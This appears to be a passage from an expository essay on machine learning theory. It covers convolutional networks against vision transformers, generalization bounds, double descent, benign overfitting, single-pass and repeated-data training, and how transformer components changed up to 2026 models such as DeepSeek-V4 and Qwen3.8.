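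Many researchers concluded that convolution was becoming obsolete. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) reported that vision transformers beat residual networks "by a significant margin" on larger datasets. According to Quanta Magazine, purely convolutional networks barely made the top ten on ImageNet at the start of 2022. Neil Houlsby, who helped develop the vision transformer, thought it quite likely that transformers or their derivatives would replace convolutional networks.

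These comparisons often set a new transformer against a convolutional design from 2015. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented an updated design, ConvNeXt, which competed well with the leading vision transformers of the time. Training a standard residual network with the methods used for transformers raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 78.8%. Step-by-step changes to the architecture, such as enlarging the filters to 7 × 7, then raised it to 82.0%, so nearly half of the total improvement came from the training methods. A transformer requiring similar computation reached 81.3%.

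At larger scale, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, pretrained a purely convolutional family called NFNets on about four billion labelled images. They compared the results with published figures for transformers, estimating how long each transformer would take to train on the same chips:

| Model | Architecture | Pretraining, thousands of core hours | ImageNet accuracy |
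|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 110 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the transformers were trained on about three billion images and the NFNets were optimised for this type of chip. Still, Smith and colleagues found no strong evidence that pretrained transformers beat pretrained convolutional networks in a fair test. They argue that computation and data matter most once a design is sensible, but concede that transformers have the practical advantage of being able to use similar components for images, text and other inputs.

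That advantage has probably mattered more than accuracy on ImageNet. The largest vision models are now mostly transformers, including those that process images for many language models. Convolution survives in smaller models and in hybrids. The largest of the DINOv3 vision models, which Meta released in August 2025, is a transformer with about seven billion parameters. Meta also trained smaller models to imitate it, and four of those were ConvNeXts.

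### The four theories after 2020

The vision transformer refuted none of the four theories, because none of them included the claim that only convolutional networks could recognise images. They still lost influence, in different ways.

The scattering transform has fared best where data are scarce. It had fallen behind learned convolutional filters as a general method for recognising photographs years before the vision transformer appeared, so the move to transformers can't explain that decline. Cosmologists have since adopted it to describe maps of the distribution of matter, because they have only one sky to observe and can't collect millions of labelled examples.

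Li, Zhang and Arora's result is also about scarce data, and it compares convolutional networks only with fully connected ones. The vision transformer is neither. It applies the same weights to every patch, so it keeps some locality and weight sharing, and a rotation that mixes pixels from different patches changes how it learns. The lower bound of $d^2$ examples therefore does not apply to it. The theorem still explains why nobody uses plain fully connected networks to recognise images, but it doesn't resolve the choice between convolutional networks and vision transformers that practitioners faced after 2020.

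In 2020 Yoav Levine, Shashua and colleagues analyzed attention using algebraic tools similar to those developed for convolutional arithmetic circuits. They predicted that adding layers helps much more than adding width only up to a depth that grows with the logarithm of the width. Experiments with transformers of 6 to 48 layers supported this prediction, and the theory implied that GPT-3 was too deep for its size.

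The theory of compositional functions depended least on convolution, because it describes the task and requires only a network whose connections can follow the task's structure. In 2024 Poggio and Maia Fraser argued that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has a suitable structure. That makes the theory relevant to any architecture but also hard to test, because it doesn't identify the structure of a particular task or predict whether training will find it.

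### Built-in symmetry at larger scale

Experience with images suggests that a built-in assumption matters less as data and computation grow. Two groups tested this on physical problems, where the symmetry is exact. The laws of motion don't depend on where an experiment takes place or which way it faces, so a network can be equivariant to rotations as well as shifts.

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of transformer to predict the motion of three to ten colliding objects. One was standard, and the other was equivariant, meaning that it had the symmetries of space built in. With few training examples, the equivariant transformer was far better. Data augmentation, which here meant randomly rotating and shifting the training scenes, closed this gap if the examples were repeated thousands of times during training.

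With practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformer still had about half the error at every computing budget. For a budget of $C$ arithmetic operations, the fitted errors were

$$L_{\text{standard}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

By these formulas, the standard transformer's error is 2.3 times as large at $10^{16}$ operations and 1.8 times as large at $10^{19}$, the largest budget tested. The lines would meet near $10^{27}$ operations, but the exponents are too uncertain to show that the gap is closing. The operation counts also leave out practical inefficiencies, so two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time.

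Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of building rotational symmetry into a network grows with the computing budget. They trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The error fell as a power of the computing budget, and the exponent depended on the architecture. For a network without built-in rotational symmetry, the exponent was 0.14, so ten times the computation reduced the error by 28%. The same increase reduced the error by 60% for eSEN, the equivariant network with the richest description of directions, which had an exponent of 0.40. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry did not change the plain network's exponent.

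Symmetry may not be the only cause of this. The networks also differed in other ways, such as how many atoms each message between parts of the network could depend on. The exponent also improved when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh gave eSEN a more detailed description of directions, although this did not change its rotational symmetry. Part of the benefit therefore comes from better geometric building blocks.

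Photographs have less exact symmetries than molecules, since sky is usually at the top and faces are usually near the centre. Convolution imposes a symmetry that holds only approximately in photographs, which may be one reason why its advantage fades with more data while the advantage of built-in symmetries in physics has persisted so far.

### The random hierarchy model from images to language

A theory can avoid some of these problems by describing the data instead of the network. Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and colleagues took this approach in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023). Their random hierarchy model generates artificial data in which each class consists of a few large parts, each part consists of smaller parts, and so on for $L$ levels. At every level, the same part can be written in $m$ interchangeable ways, like synonyms.

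To classify such data efficiently, a network has to discover the synonyms. It can do so because synonyms have the same statistical relationship with the class. Each additional level obscures this relationship further and multiplies the number of examples needed by $m$. With $n_c$ classes, a deep network therefore needs about

$$P^* \approx n_c\,m^L$$

examples. Take eight classes, four synonyms, three levels and two smaller parts in every part. The source can then produce 8 × 4⁷ = 131,072 different inputs, since each requires seven choices among synonyms. The formula gives 8 × 4³ = 512 examples. When Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep convolutional networks on data of this kind, the error fell at about the predicted number, and at the same point the networks began to represent synonyms alike. Shallow networks needed a number of examples that grew exponentially with the length of the input.

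The formula comes from correlations in the data, which made the theory easy to apply beyond the convolutional networks used in the first experiments. In 2024 Cagnetta and Wyart applied it to predicting the next token of a text. In their model, tokens far apart are weakly correlated, and a network needs more data to detect weaker correlations. More training text should therefore let a language model use a longer context. They confirmed the predicted relation between context length, amount of data and error with models trained on Shakespeare's plays and on Wikipedia.

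Theorists returned to convolutional networks in 2025. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted that, on their artificial languages, these networks would improve faster with more data than transformers, and experiments supported the prediction. The networks' local, shared filters match the way the data were built. Transformers are the standard choice for natural language, perhaps because real sentences don't divide into parts at fixed positions as the artificial ones do. The theory explains how hierarchy can make learning easier, but its artificial languages lack the irregularity that may give attention an advantage.

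### Images assembled from patches

A more recent theory makes predictions about individual images. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. A network learns to remove the noise by training on images with added noise.

Mathematicians can write down the perfect solution to this exercise. If $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ are the training images and $x$ is a noisy picture, then, leaving out a rescaling, the best estimate of the clean picture is

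$$\hat{x} = \sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-\varphi_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and the weights add up to one. As the noise shrinks, the closest training image takes over. A network that learned its task perfectly could only reproduce its training images, so real diffusion models owe their originality to imperfect learning.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, traced this imperfection to locality and weight sharing. Because of locality, the network must estimate each pixel from a small patch around it, so the weights depend on comparisons between patches instead of whole images, and the estimates for different pixels can be based on different training images. Because of weight sharing, the estimate for a pixel also doesn't depend on the pixel's position, so it may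 be based on a patch from anywhere in any training image. The result is a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally.

Their simplest example has two training images, one all white and one all black. The perfect solution can produce only those two. Suppose white is 1, black is −1, $\sigma$ is 1, and patches are 3 × 3 pixels. If the nine noisy values in the patch around a pixel add up to 1, white gets a weight of 0.88 and the estimate for the pixel is 0.76. Where they add up to −1, the estimate is −0.76. Some regions therefore turn white and others black. The final picture can be any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its patch, and there are an enormous number of such patterns.

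The theory needs no trained weights. Its only adjustable quantity is the patch size at each step, which Kamb and Ganguli chose by comparing the theory with trained networks. They gave the theory and the networks the same noise and compared 100 of the resulting pictures pixel by pixel. The table shows the median $r^2$ (1 is a perfect match) for CIFAR-10. U-Nets are networks that shrink an image and enlarge it again.

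| Trained network | Patch theory | Memorising training images |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| U-Net | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| U-Net with attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The theory also reproduced some of the networks' typical mistakes. Networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes produce trousers with three legs. In the late steps each patch is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture forms a leg without any information about how many legs are elsewhere.

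Attention breaks the assumption of locality, and the theory's predictions clearly match the network's outputs less well when it is present. Part of the drop may come from the patch sizes, which Kamb and Ganguli took from the residual network instead of fitting new ones for the attention network. In the largest group of pictures, the network with attention seemed to turn the theory's mosaic into a coherent object, often by sharpening the foreground and smoothing the background. Kamb and Ganguli have no quantitative theory of how this happens.

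*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) has since questioned the explanation for locality as well, arguing that locality comes from the images rather than from convolution. The best linear method of removing noise, the Wiener filter, estimates each pixel as a weighted sum of all the noisy pixels, with weights determined by correlations in the training data. Suppose an image has just two pixels, each with variance 1 and noise of variance 1. When estimating one pixel, the filter gives the other a weight of 0.28 if their correlation is 0.9, but only 0.03 if it is 0.1. In natural photographs, nearby pixels are strongly correlated and distant ones are not, so the filter is local without being designed to be.

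According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), trained networks depend on the same surrounding pixels as this filter. On photographs of aligned faces, where distant parts of the picture are correlated, both use distant pixels. Imperceptible changes to the training images can also alter which pixels a network uses.

One of Kamb and Ganguli's own observations supports this account. Their residual network can use at most 17 × 17 pixels at once, so its design forces it to be local. Their U-Net is also convolutional but can use the whole 32 × 32 image, so its design doesn't force it to be local. It still came to rely on patches of 3 × 3 pixels in the last steps.

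Researchers kept using the patch formula after the explanation for it changed, and adding the locality found in the data made it more accurate. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, showed that Kamb and Ganguli's model, the version by Lukoianov and colleagues and an earlier model of their own are special cases of one formula and differ mainly in how they choose the patches. All three treated each pixel as either inside or outside the patch. Niedoba and colleagues instead let a pixel's influence fade gradually, which reduced the error of their own earlier model and of Lukoianov and colleagues' version. They also note that diffusion models with different architectures often turn the same noise into nearly identical pictures, which would be surprising if convolution were the source of their common behaviour.

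## Theories of generalization and the move to single-pass training

Besides replacing convolutional networks, practitioners have changed how often they train a network on the same data. Around 2016, they typically trained an image network on the same pictures dozens of times, until it fitted nearly all of them, and theorists wanted to know why it still did well on new pictures. A few years later, developers were training language models on so much text that they used most of it only once, and the theorists' question lost much of its practical importance. The question has since regained some importance because suitable text is running short.

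### Counting models to bound the error

The generalization gap is the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data. Classical learning theory bounds this gap by counting the models that training could have produced.

Suppose there are at most $2^C$ of them, so that $C$ bits are enough to record which one training picked. If someone fixes a single model in advance, the chance that its error on $n$ random examples understates its true error by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. With $2^C$ models to choose from, the chance that at least one of them misleads this badly is at most $2^C$ times as large. Setting that chance to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

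$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 50,000 training images and four bits per parameter, the bound for a model with 100 parameters is about 0.05, or five percentage points of error. For a small image network with 1.65 million parameters, it is 6.8. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the second bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules out no possible error rate.

Theorists had subtler measures of the capacity of a class of models than its number of parameters. One is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that a class has a general guarantee of a small generalization gap exactly when such a capacity is finite, and that capacity need not follow the number of parameters. For example, the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have one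 parameter but an infinite VC dimension. Theorists could therefore reasonably hope that a huge neural network might turn out to be simple by the right measure.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested that hope in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the label of every CIFAR-10 training image with one of the ten classes chosen at random, then trained standard networks as before. The table shows the results without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or other explicit aids to generalization.

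| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional), small version | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet, small version | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

The networks memorised labels unrelated to the images and also fitted images made of noise. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

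The two runs of the Inception network differed only in their labels, but the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the training method must hold for both runs, so it can't be lower than 90 points, even for the network trained on true labels. VC dimension therefore can't explain the smaller gap, and neither can Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. Uniform stability, which measures how much one training example can affect the result, can't explain it either, because its definition doesn't depend on the labels.

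Explicit regularization, which includes techniques such as weight decay that discourage complicated models, did not fully explain why networks generalize. Switching all of it off on ImageNet lowered test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, a substantial drop but still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

### Bounds that grew with more data

Theorists could still make their bounds depend on the trained network. Networks trained on true labels tended to have smaller weights and to classify their examples by a wider margin, so several groups proposed bounds based on these quantities. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured such bounds and found that they could increase as the training set grew, while the actual error fell.

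They also built cases in which uniform convergence, the method behind all these bounds, must fail. Uniform convergence guarantees that training error and true error are close for every model in the class at once. In one example, a linear classifier receives inputs that contain a small reliable signal and a very large number of random noise coordinates. After one training step, the classifier has stored both the signal and the noise of each training example. Suppose the signal adds 0.5 to the score for the correct class. On a new example, the stored noise adds only about ±0.1, because it is unrelated to the new noise, so the classifier is right. If the noise in the training examples is reversed, the stored noise contributes −1, the total is about −0.5, and the classifier gets every one of them wrong.

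The reversed data set is as likely as the original, so a uniform bound has to hold for it too. On the reversed set, the classifier's observed error is 100% while its true error is near zero. The bound can therefore be no better than about 1, even though the classifier generalizes well.

### The dispute of 2026

Ten years after the random-label experiment, an essay called *The paper that killed deep learning theory* said the experiment had "arguably killed" the classical approach. Its author called this a bit of an exaggeration, and by deep learning theory he meant only the attempt to derive generalization bounds from statistical learning theory. A reader objected that he was treating very different kinds of theory as one. Theories of very wide networks, including the neural tangent kernel, offer an account of generalization that does not use the VC dimension. A sequel, *the other paper that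 killed deep learning theory*, presented Nagarajan and Kolter's result as the final blow and said that nobody had yet found bounds that both escape it and explain practice. Within days, after rereading the work on infinitely wide and deep networks, he softened his position in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*.

Sterkenburg and his co-authors argue that the random-label experiment shows that large networks do not meet the conditions of the classical theorems. It cannot refute the theorems themselves, since they are mathematics. A guarantee that covers every possible source of data requires a simple class of models, but a complex class can still do well on the data that people actually have. The classical theory therefore remains true but does not explain the success of deep networks.

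A critic could reply that this is not survival in the sense that matters here, and the research programme's record supports that objection. In 2022, *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* still found no satisfactory explanation for generalization after years of effort. But the bounds failed on the image networks of their own day, as the neural tangent kernel had, so changing designs were not to blame.

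### Double descent

The next theories began from the fact that a model can fit its training data perfectly and still predict well. Statisticians had long taught that error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as models grow, because a model that is too small misses real patterns and one that is too large fits noise. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), by Mikhail Belkin and colleagues, extended the curve to larger models. The error peaks at the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls a second time as the model grows further. They named this pattern double descent.

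In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the pattern in residual networks and transformers. They also found it when they varied the amount of data instead of the model. Near the threshold, even a fourfold increase in training examples could make a network worse.

Linear regression shows why. Let a model have $p$ parameters and $n$ examples, and let $g = p/n$. Each target is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the squares of the true weights add up to $r^2$. If $g$ is above 1, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squares. For independent inputs of equal variance, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the error on new data, over and above the unavoidable noise, for large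 $p$ and $n$:

$$\text{error} = \begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{g}{1-g} & g<1\\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac{1}{g}\right)+\sigma^2\,\dfrac{1}{g-1} & g>1\end{cases}$$

The terms with $\sigma^2$ come from fitting noise. The term with $r^2$ comes from the part of the true pattern that the model misses because it has too few examples to determine all its weights. The table uses $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $r^2 = 5$. Its last column gives the error for ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, with the penalty set to its best value.

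| $g = p/n$ | Error from noise | Error from missed pattern | Total | Total with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1.6 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

When $g$ is near 1, roughly one set of weights fits the training data, and those weights may have to be very large to reproduce the noise. With twice as many parameters as examples, the model can fit the noise using many small weights, which do less harm.

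Each row up the table corresponds to more data for a model of fixed size. With 200 parameters, going from 100 examples to 182 lowers $g$ from 2 to 1.1 and triples the error. With the best penalty, the error falls with every increase in data.

In the table, the second descent never reaches the low error at the top, where there are more examples than parameters. Hastie and colleagues prove that for such inputs the tuned penalty always gives lower error than a perfect fit. Very large models do best only under other assumptions, for instance when thousands of inputs all reflect a few hidden causes, so that each additional input helps to reveal them. Deep networks can also avoid the peak in error. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that their error most often fell steadily with size, and that double descent appeared when the researchers added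 wrong labels to the training set.

### Where the noise can hide

Fitting noise without harming predictions is called benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when this happens. Inputs usually vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. A weight along a low-variance direction hardly affects predictions, so the model can store the noise there.

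Suppose $k$ directions have high variance and the rest have low variance. Ignoring constants, the error from noise is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{n}{R}\right), \qquad R = \frac{\big(\sum\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum\lambda_i^2}$$

where the sums run over the variances $\lambda_i$ of the low-variance directions. If these variances are all equal, $R$ is simply the number of such directions. With 100 examples, five important directions and 10,000 unimportant ones, the bracket is 0.05 + 0.01, so perfect fitting costs about 6% of the noise variance. With 1,000 unimportant directions the cost is 15%. The unimportant directions must greatly outnumber the examples, and their combined variance must stay small compared with $n$, or they would distort the real pattern too.

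This answer is exact and surprising, but it applies only to linear regression. Bartlett and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply even to networks in the lazy regime, whose features lack the independence it assumes. They called extending it to deep networks "an important open problem". Seven years later, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) still studies linear regression, but with models that minimise a measure of size other than the sum of squares.

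Theorists often summarise this work as showing that training is biased towards the simplest model that fits the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the meaning of "simple" has changed. Classical theorems relate the generalization gap to the capacity of a whole class of models. The newer accounts rely instead on a property of a single model, such as small weights, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem linking such a property to good predictions. Zhang and colleagues had already run into this problem in 2016. Their kernel method classified handwritten digits with 1.2% error and a weight norm of 220. When they first filtered the images with wavelets, the norm rose to 390 but the error halved. Small weights are therefore an advantage only relative to a particular representation of the data, and why that representation suits the task still has to be explained.

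### One pass over the text

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on 300 billion tokens. The training run went through Wikipedia about three times but made less than one full pass over the filtered web pages that supplied most of the data. The model had fewer parameters than training tokens and came nowhere near fitting its training data perfectly, since the next word in a text can't always be predicted.

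In single-pass training, the generalization gap nearly disappears for a simple reason. Let $\theta_{t-1}$ be the parameters just before step $t$, and let $x_t$ be the next piece of text. The model has not seen $x_t$ before, so its loss $\ell$ on it is on average the same as its loss on any new text from the same source:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta_{t-1},x_t)\big] = L_{\text{new}}(\theta_{t-1})$$

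In single-pass training, the loss is computed on examples the network hasn't yet trained on, so the training loss already measures performance on unseen data. A network also can't memorise random labels in a single pass. Zhang and colleagues noted that their networks began to fit such labels only after several passes, which was possible because the labels stayed the same each time.

A developer who wants a better language model must then lower the training loss, with a larger model, more text or a better optimizer. Theories of the generalization gap help little with that. Belkin's double descent curve dates from 2018 and the theorem on benign overfitting from 2019, so frontier practice moved away from their subject almost as soon as they appeared. This case fits the objection about changing designs better than the earlier ones do, but the important change was in the training regime. Researchers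 had already observed double descent in transformers, so the new architecture would not have made it irrelevant.

Nakkiran, Behnam Neyshabur and Hanie Sedghi looked for a connection between multi-pass and single-pass training in their "deep bootstrap" experiment of 2020. CIFAR-10 has far too few images for this, so they used a generative model to produce several million similar ones. They trained one network on 50,000 images for 100 passes, and an identical network for the same number of steps on five million different images, each used once. The two networks' errors on new images stayed close until the first had almost fitted its training set. Convolutional networks did better than fully connected ones on repeated data and also learned faster on fresh data.

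The experiment splits the error on new data into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{error of the single-pass twin} + \text{difference between the twins}$$

If the difference between training on repeated data and training on fresh data is small, a theory of how fast networks learn from fresh data also covers most of what happens with repeated data. The experiment also suggests that data augmentation helps because altered pictures take longer to fit, which keeps the network close to the one trained on fresh data for longer. These findings are observations about image classifiers, without a theorem to predict when the difference will be small.

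Practical advice carries over less well. In *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024), Lechao Xiao argued that the aim had shifted from closing the generalization gap to lowering the loss through scale, and that several popular rules were suited to the earlier aim. Researchers had recommended weight decay, large learning rates and small batches because these were thought to steer training towards solutions that generalize. In his experiments with language model pretraining, the rules no longer held in that form. He also showed pairs of methods in which the one that does better at small scale does worse at large scale. A laboratory that can do only one full-size run cannot compare two such methods directly at that scale.

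### Error bounds for language models

Single-pass training unexpectedly improved the old bounds. The formula at the start depends on the number of bits needed to describe the model, divided by the number of training examples. The small image network used 132 bits per image. Developers who divide their compute efficiently train on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so at four bits per parameter a language model uses 0.2 bits per token. The formula then gives a bound of about 0.26, compared with 6.8 for the image network.

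This comparison is rough because the formula assumes independent examples and an error between 0 and 1, whereas the tokens in a text depend on one another and the usual loss has no upper limit. In 2023, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, but they had to compress the models so severely that they produced poor text.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Marc Finzi and colleagues replaced the assumption of independence with an inequality for sequences in which each token may depend on those before it. Their bound depends on three quantities: the number of parameters per token, the variability of the loss, and the accuracy lost by storing the parameters with fewer bits. When the data and the model grow in proportion, the first stays constant and the other two shrink, so the bound on the generalization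 gap shrinks too. Zico Kolter, a co-author, had helped to show in 2019 that earlier bounds moved in the wrong direction.

Even so, few developers needed the bound, since they can measure the loss on new text directly. It also covers only text from the same source as the training data, not performance on other tasks. And it works only if the trained model can be stored in few bits. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this point about earlier bounds of the same family, arguing that they are tight when compressible models happen to fit the data, and that the theorem doesn't guarantee such a fit.

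### Repeated data again

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that sometime between 2026 and 2032, language models would use up the stock of public text written by people. To keep increasing the amount of training, developers can generate synthetic text or train on the same text more than once.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repetition in 2023 with about 400 training runs, the largest on 900 billion tokens. They fitted a formula in which $U$ different tokens, repeated $R$ times after the first pass, are worth

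$$D = U\left[1+15.4\left(1-e^{-R/15.4}\right)\right]$$

fresh tokens. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, almost as much as four times the text would be. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6 times, and forty passes 15.2. However long the training, the value never exceeds 16.4 times. A few passes therefore cost almost nothing, and the single-pass picture remains a good approximation.

Konwoo Kim and colleagues went to the other extreme in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). They fixed the text at 200 million tokens, allowed unlimited computation, and trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, or seven parameters per token. The efficient ratio would be one parameter for every twenty tokens. With the usual settings, more passes and larger models eventually raised the loss on new text, which is the overfitting described in older textbooks. Stronger weight decay, a remedy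 from the same textbooks, prevented this. The best value was 30 times the customary one, and with it the loss fell steadily as models grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, another old technique, lowered the loss further. They estimate that the combined method needs about a fifth as much text as their baseline to reach the same loss.

How soon repeated training on the same text stops helping also depends on the training objective. In 2025, Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues compared ordinary language models with diffusion models for text, which learn to fill in hidden words at varying positions. The diffusion models benefited from many more passes over the data. Each pass hides different words, which has an effect similar to data augmentation for images.

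Theorists had already studied the pattern that Kim and colleagues found. Weight decay corresponds to the penalty in ridge regression, and the last column of the regression table shows how a well-chosen penalty affects the peak at the interpolation threshold. In 2020, Nakkiran and colleagues proved that for certain linear models with the best penalty, the error never rises as the data or the model grows. Nobody could have derived from this proof that weight decay in a transformer should be multiplied by 30, and 200 million tokens is a tiny amount of text by current standards. But the proof described the right remedy before language model developers needed it. Xiao's warning now also applies in the opposite direction, because the customary weight decay was chosen for single-pass training.

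Training with multiple passes over the data could return, and the objection depends on replaced practices not returning. Replaced architectures have mostly not come back, but the number of passes depends on how much data there is relative to the available computation, and that balance can shift back. The same shift could make Finzi's bound vacuous again. At seven parameters per token and four bits per parameter, a model uses 28 bits per token, and the simple formula gives 3.1.

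## The transformer since 2017 and the theory written about it

Nearly all language model developers still use the transformer, the architecture that Google researchers published in 2017, though they have changed their training methods several times. It has now lasted nine years, longer than the eight years that convolutional networks had led image recognition before the vision transformer challenged them. This long use makes the transformer a strong candidate for theoretical study, but developers have replaced or altered almost every part of it, so a theorem about the 2017 version may not hold for a 2026 version.

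### The parts and their replacements

A transformer alternates attention layers with small networks called feed-forward layers. Both kinds of layer add their output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. The original design computes attention weights with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score for how well a query matches a key and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials.

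Two papers from 2026 show how much the transformer's parts have changed. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen team.

| Part | Transformer of 2017 | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Layer normalization | RMS normalization | RMS normalization |
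| Position | Wave patterns added to the input | Rotated queries and keys | Rotated queries and keys in every fourth layer |
| Feed-forward layer | One network for all tokens | Mixture of experts | Mixture of experts |
| Attention | Softmax over all tokens | Softmax over compressed text and recent tokens | Three linear layers for every softmax layer |
| Residual stream | One | Several, with constrained mixing | Four, with a gate |
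| Optimizer | Adam | Muon for most weights | Muon for most weights |

Normalization keeps the numbers in a network at a steady size. Layer normalization subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so it turns (1, 7) into (−1, 1). RMS normalization, which dates from 2019, only divides by the root mean square, which is 5 here, so the result is (0.2, 1.4). The 2017 transformer normalized after each layer had added its output, but developers soon moved this step to the start of the layer because this improved training. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) found that every current implementation had already made this change.

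The match between a query and a key does not depend on where the two tokens are, so the network needs separate information about position. The original transformer added a different pattern of sine and cosine values to the input at each position. Rotary position embedding, introduced in 2021, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. At 10 degrees per position, a query at position 7 rotates by 70 degrees and a key at position 5 by 50. Their match depends on the difference of 20 degrees, which is the same for positions 107 and 105. The Qwen team tried full-attention layers with no position information. This hardly changed pretraining, but after later training the model more often failed to stop writing.

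Developers replaced the simple nonlinear function in the feed-forward layer with gated versions such as SwiGLU (2020), which multiply two sets of hidden values so that one set controls how much of the other gets through. A mixture of experts has many small feed-forward networks instead of one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion, about 3%, for any one token.

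Attention has changed most in recent years, because the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A text of a million tokens contains about 500 billion pairs of tokens, and the model must also store a key and a value for every earlier token in a cache. DeepSeek-V4 keeps softmax but merges the keys and values of neighbouring tokens. Some of its layers pick out the best-matching merged entries, while others merge far more tokens at a time and use all the entries. At a million tokens, it needs 27% of the computation per new token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor needed. By September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* had replaced the two kinds of compression with a single kind and made layers share their stored keys and values.

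The Qwen team uses linear attention in three layers out of four. A linear-attention layer has no softmax and summarises the earlier text in a memory of fixed size, as recurrent networks did. State-space layers such as Mamba-2 are a related kind of recurrent layer, and designers can swap one kind for the other. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares three 31.6-billion-parameter models that are almost identical apart from their recurrent layers.

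Even the residual stream has changed. Hyper-connections, introduced in 2024, give each token several parallel streams and mix them between layers. DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable. To prevent that, it required the mixing weights to be nonnegative and to sum to one along every row and column of the mixing matrix. Such a matrix can't amplify a signal, and neither can a product of any number of them, so the guarantee holds at any depth. This simple piece of mathematics is used directly in one of the largest open models.

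Adam, the usual optimizer since before 2017, rescales the step for each weight separately. Muon, introduced in 2024, treats a weight matrix as a whole. The gradient of a matrix is usually much stronger along some directions than others, and Muon makes the step about equally strong along all of them. For example, a gradient with strengths 10 and 0.1 becomes a step with strengths 1 and 1. Both companies keep a version of Adam for some parameters, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers. The optimizer also affects the architecture, as Recht observed of earlier networks. In the part of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash that reads images, the designers replaced a convolution with a plain linear layer to suit Muon.

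### How much the changes matter

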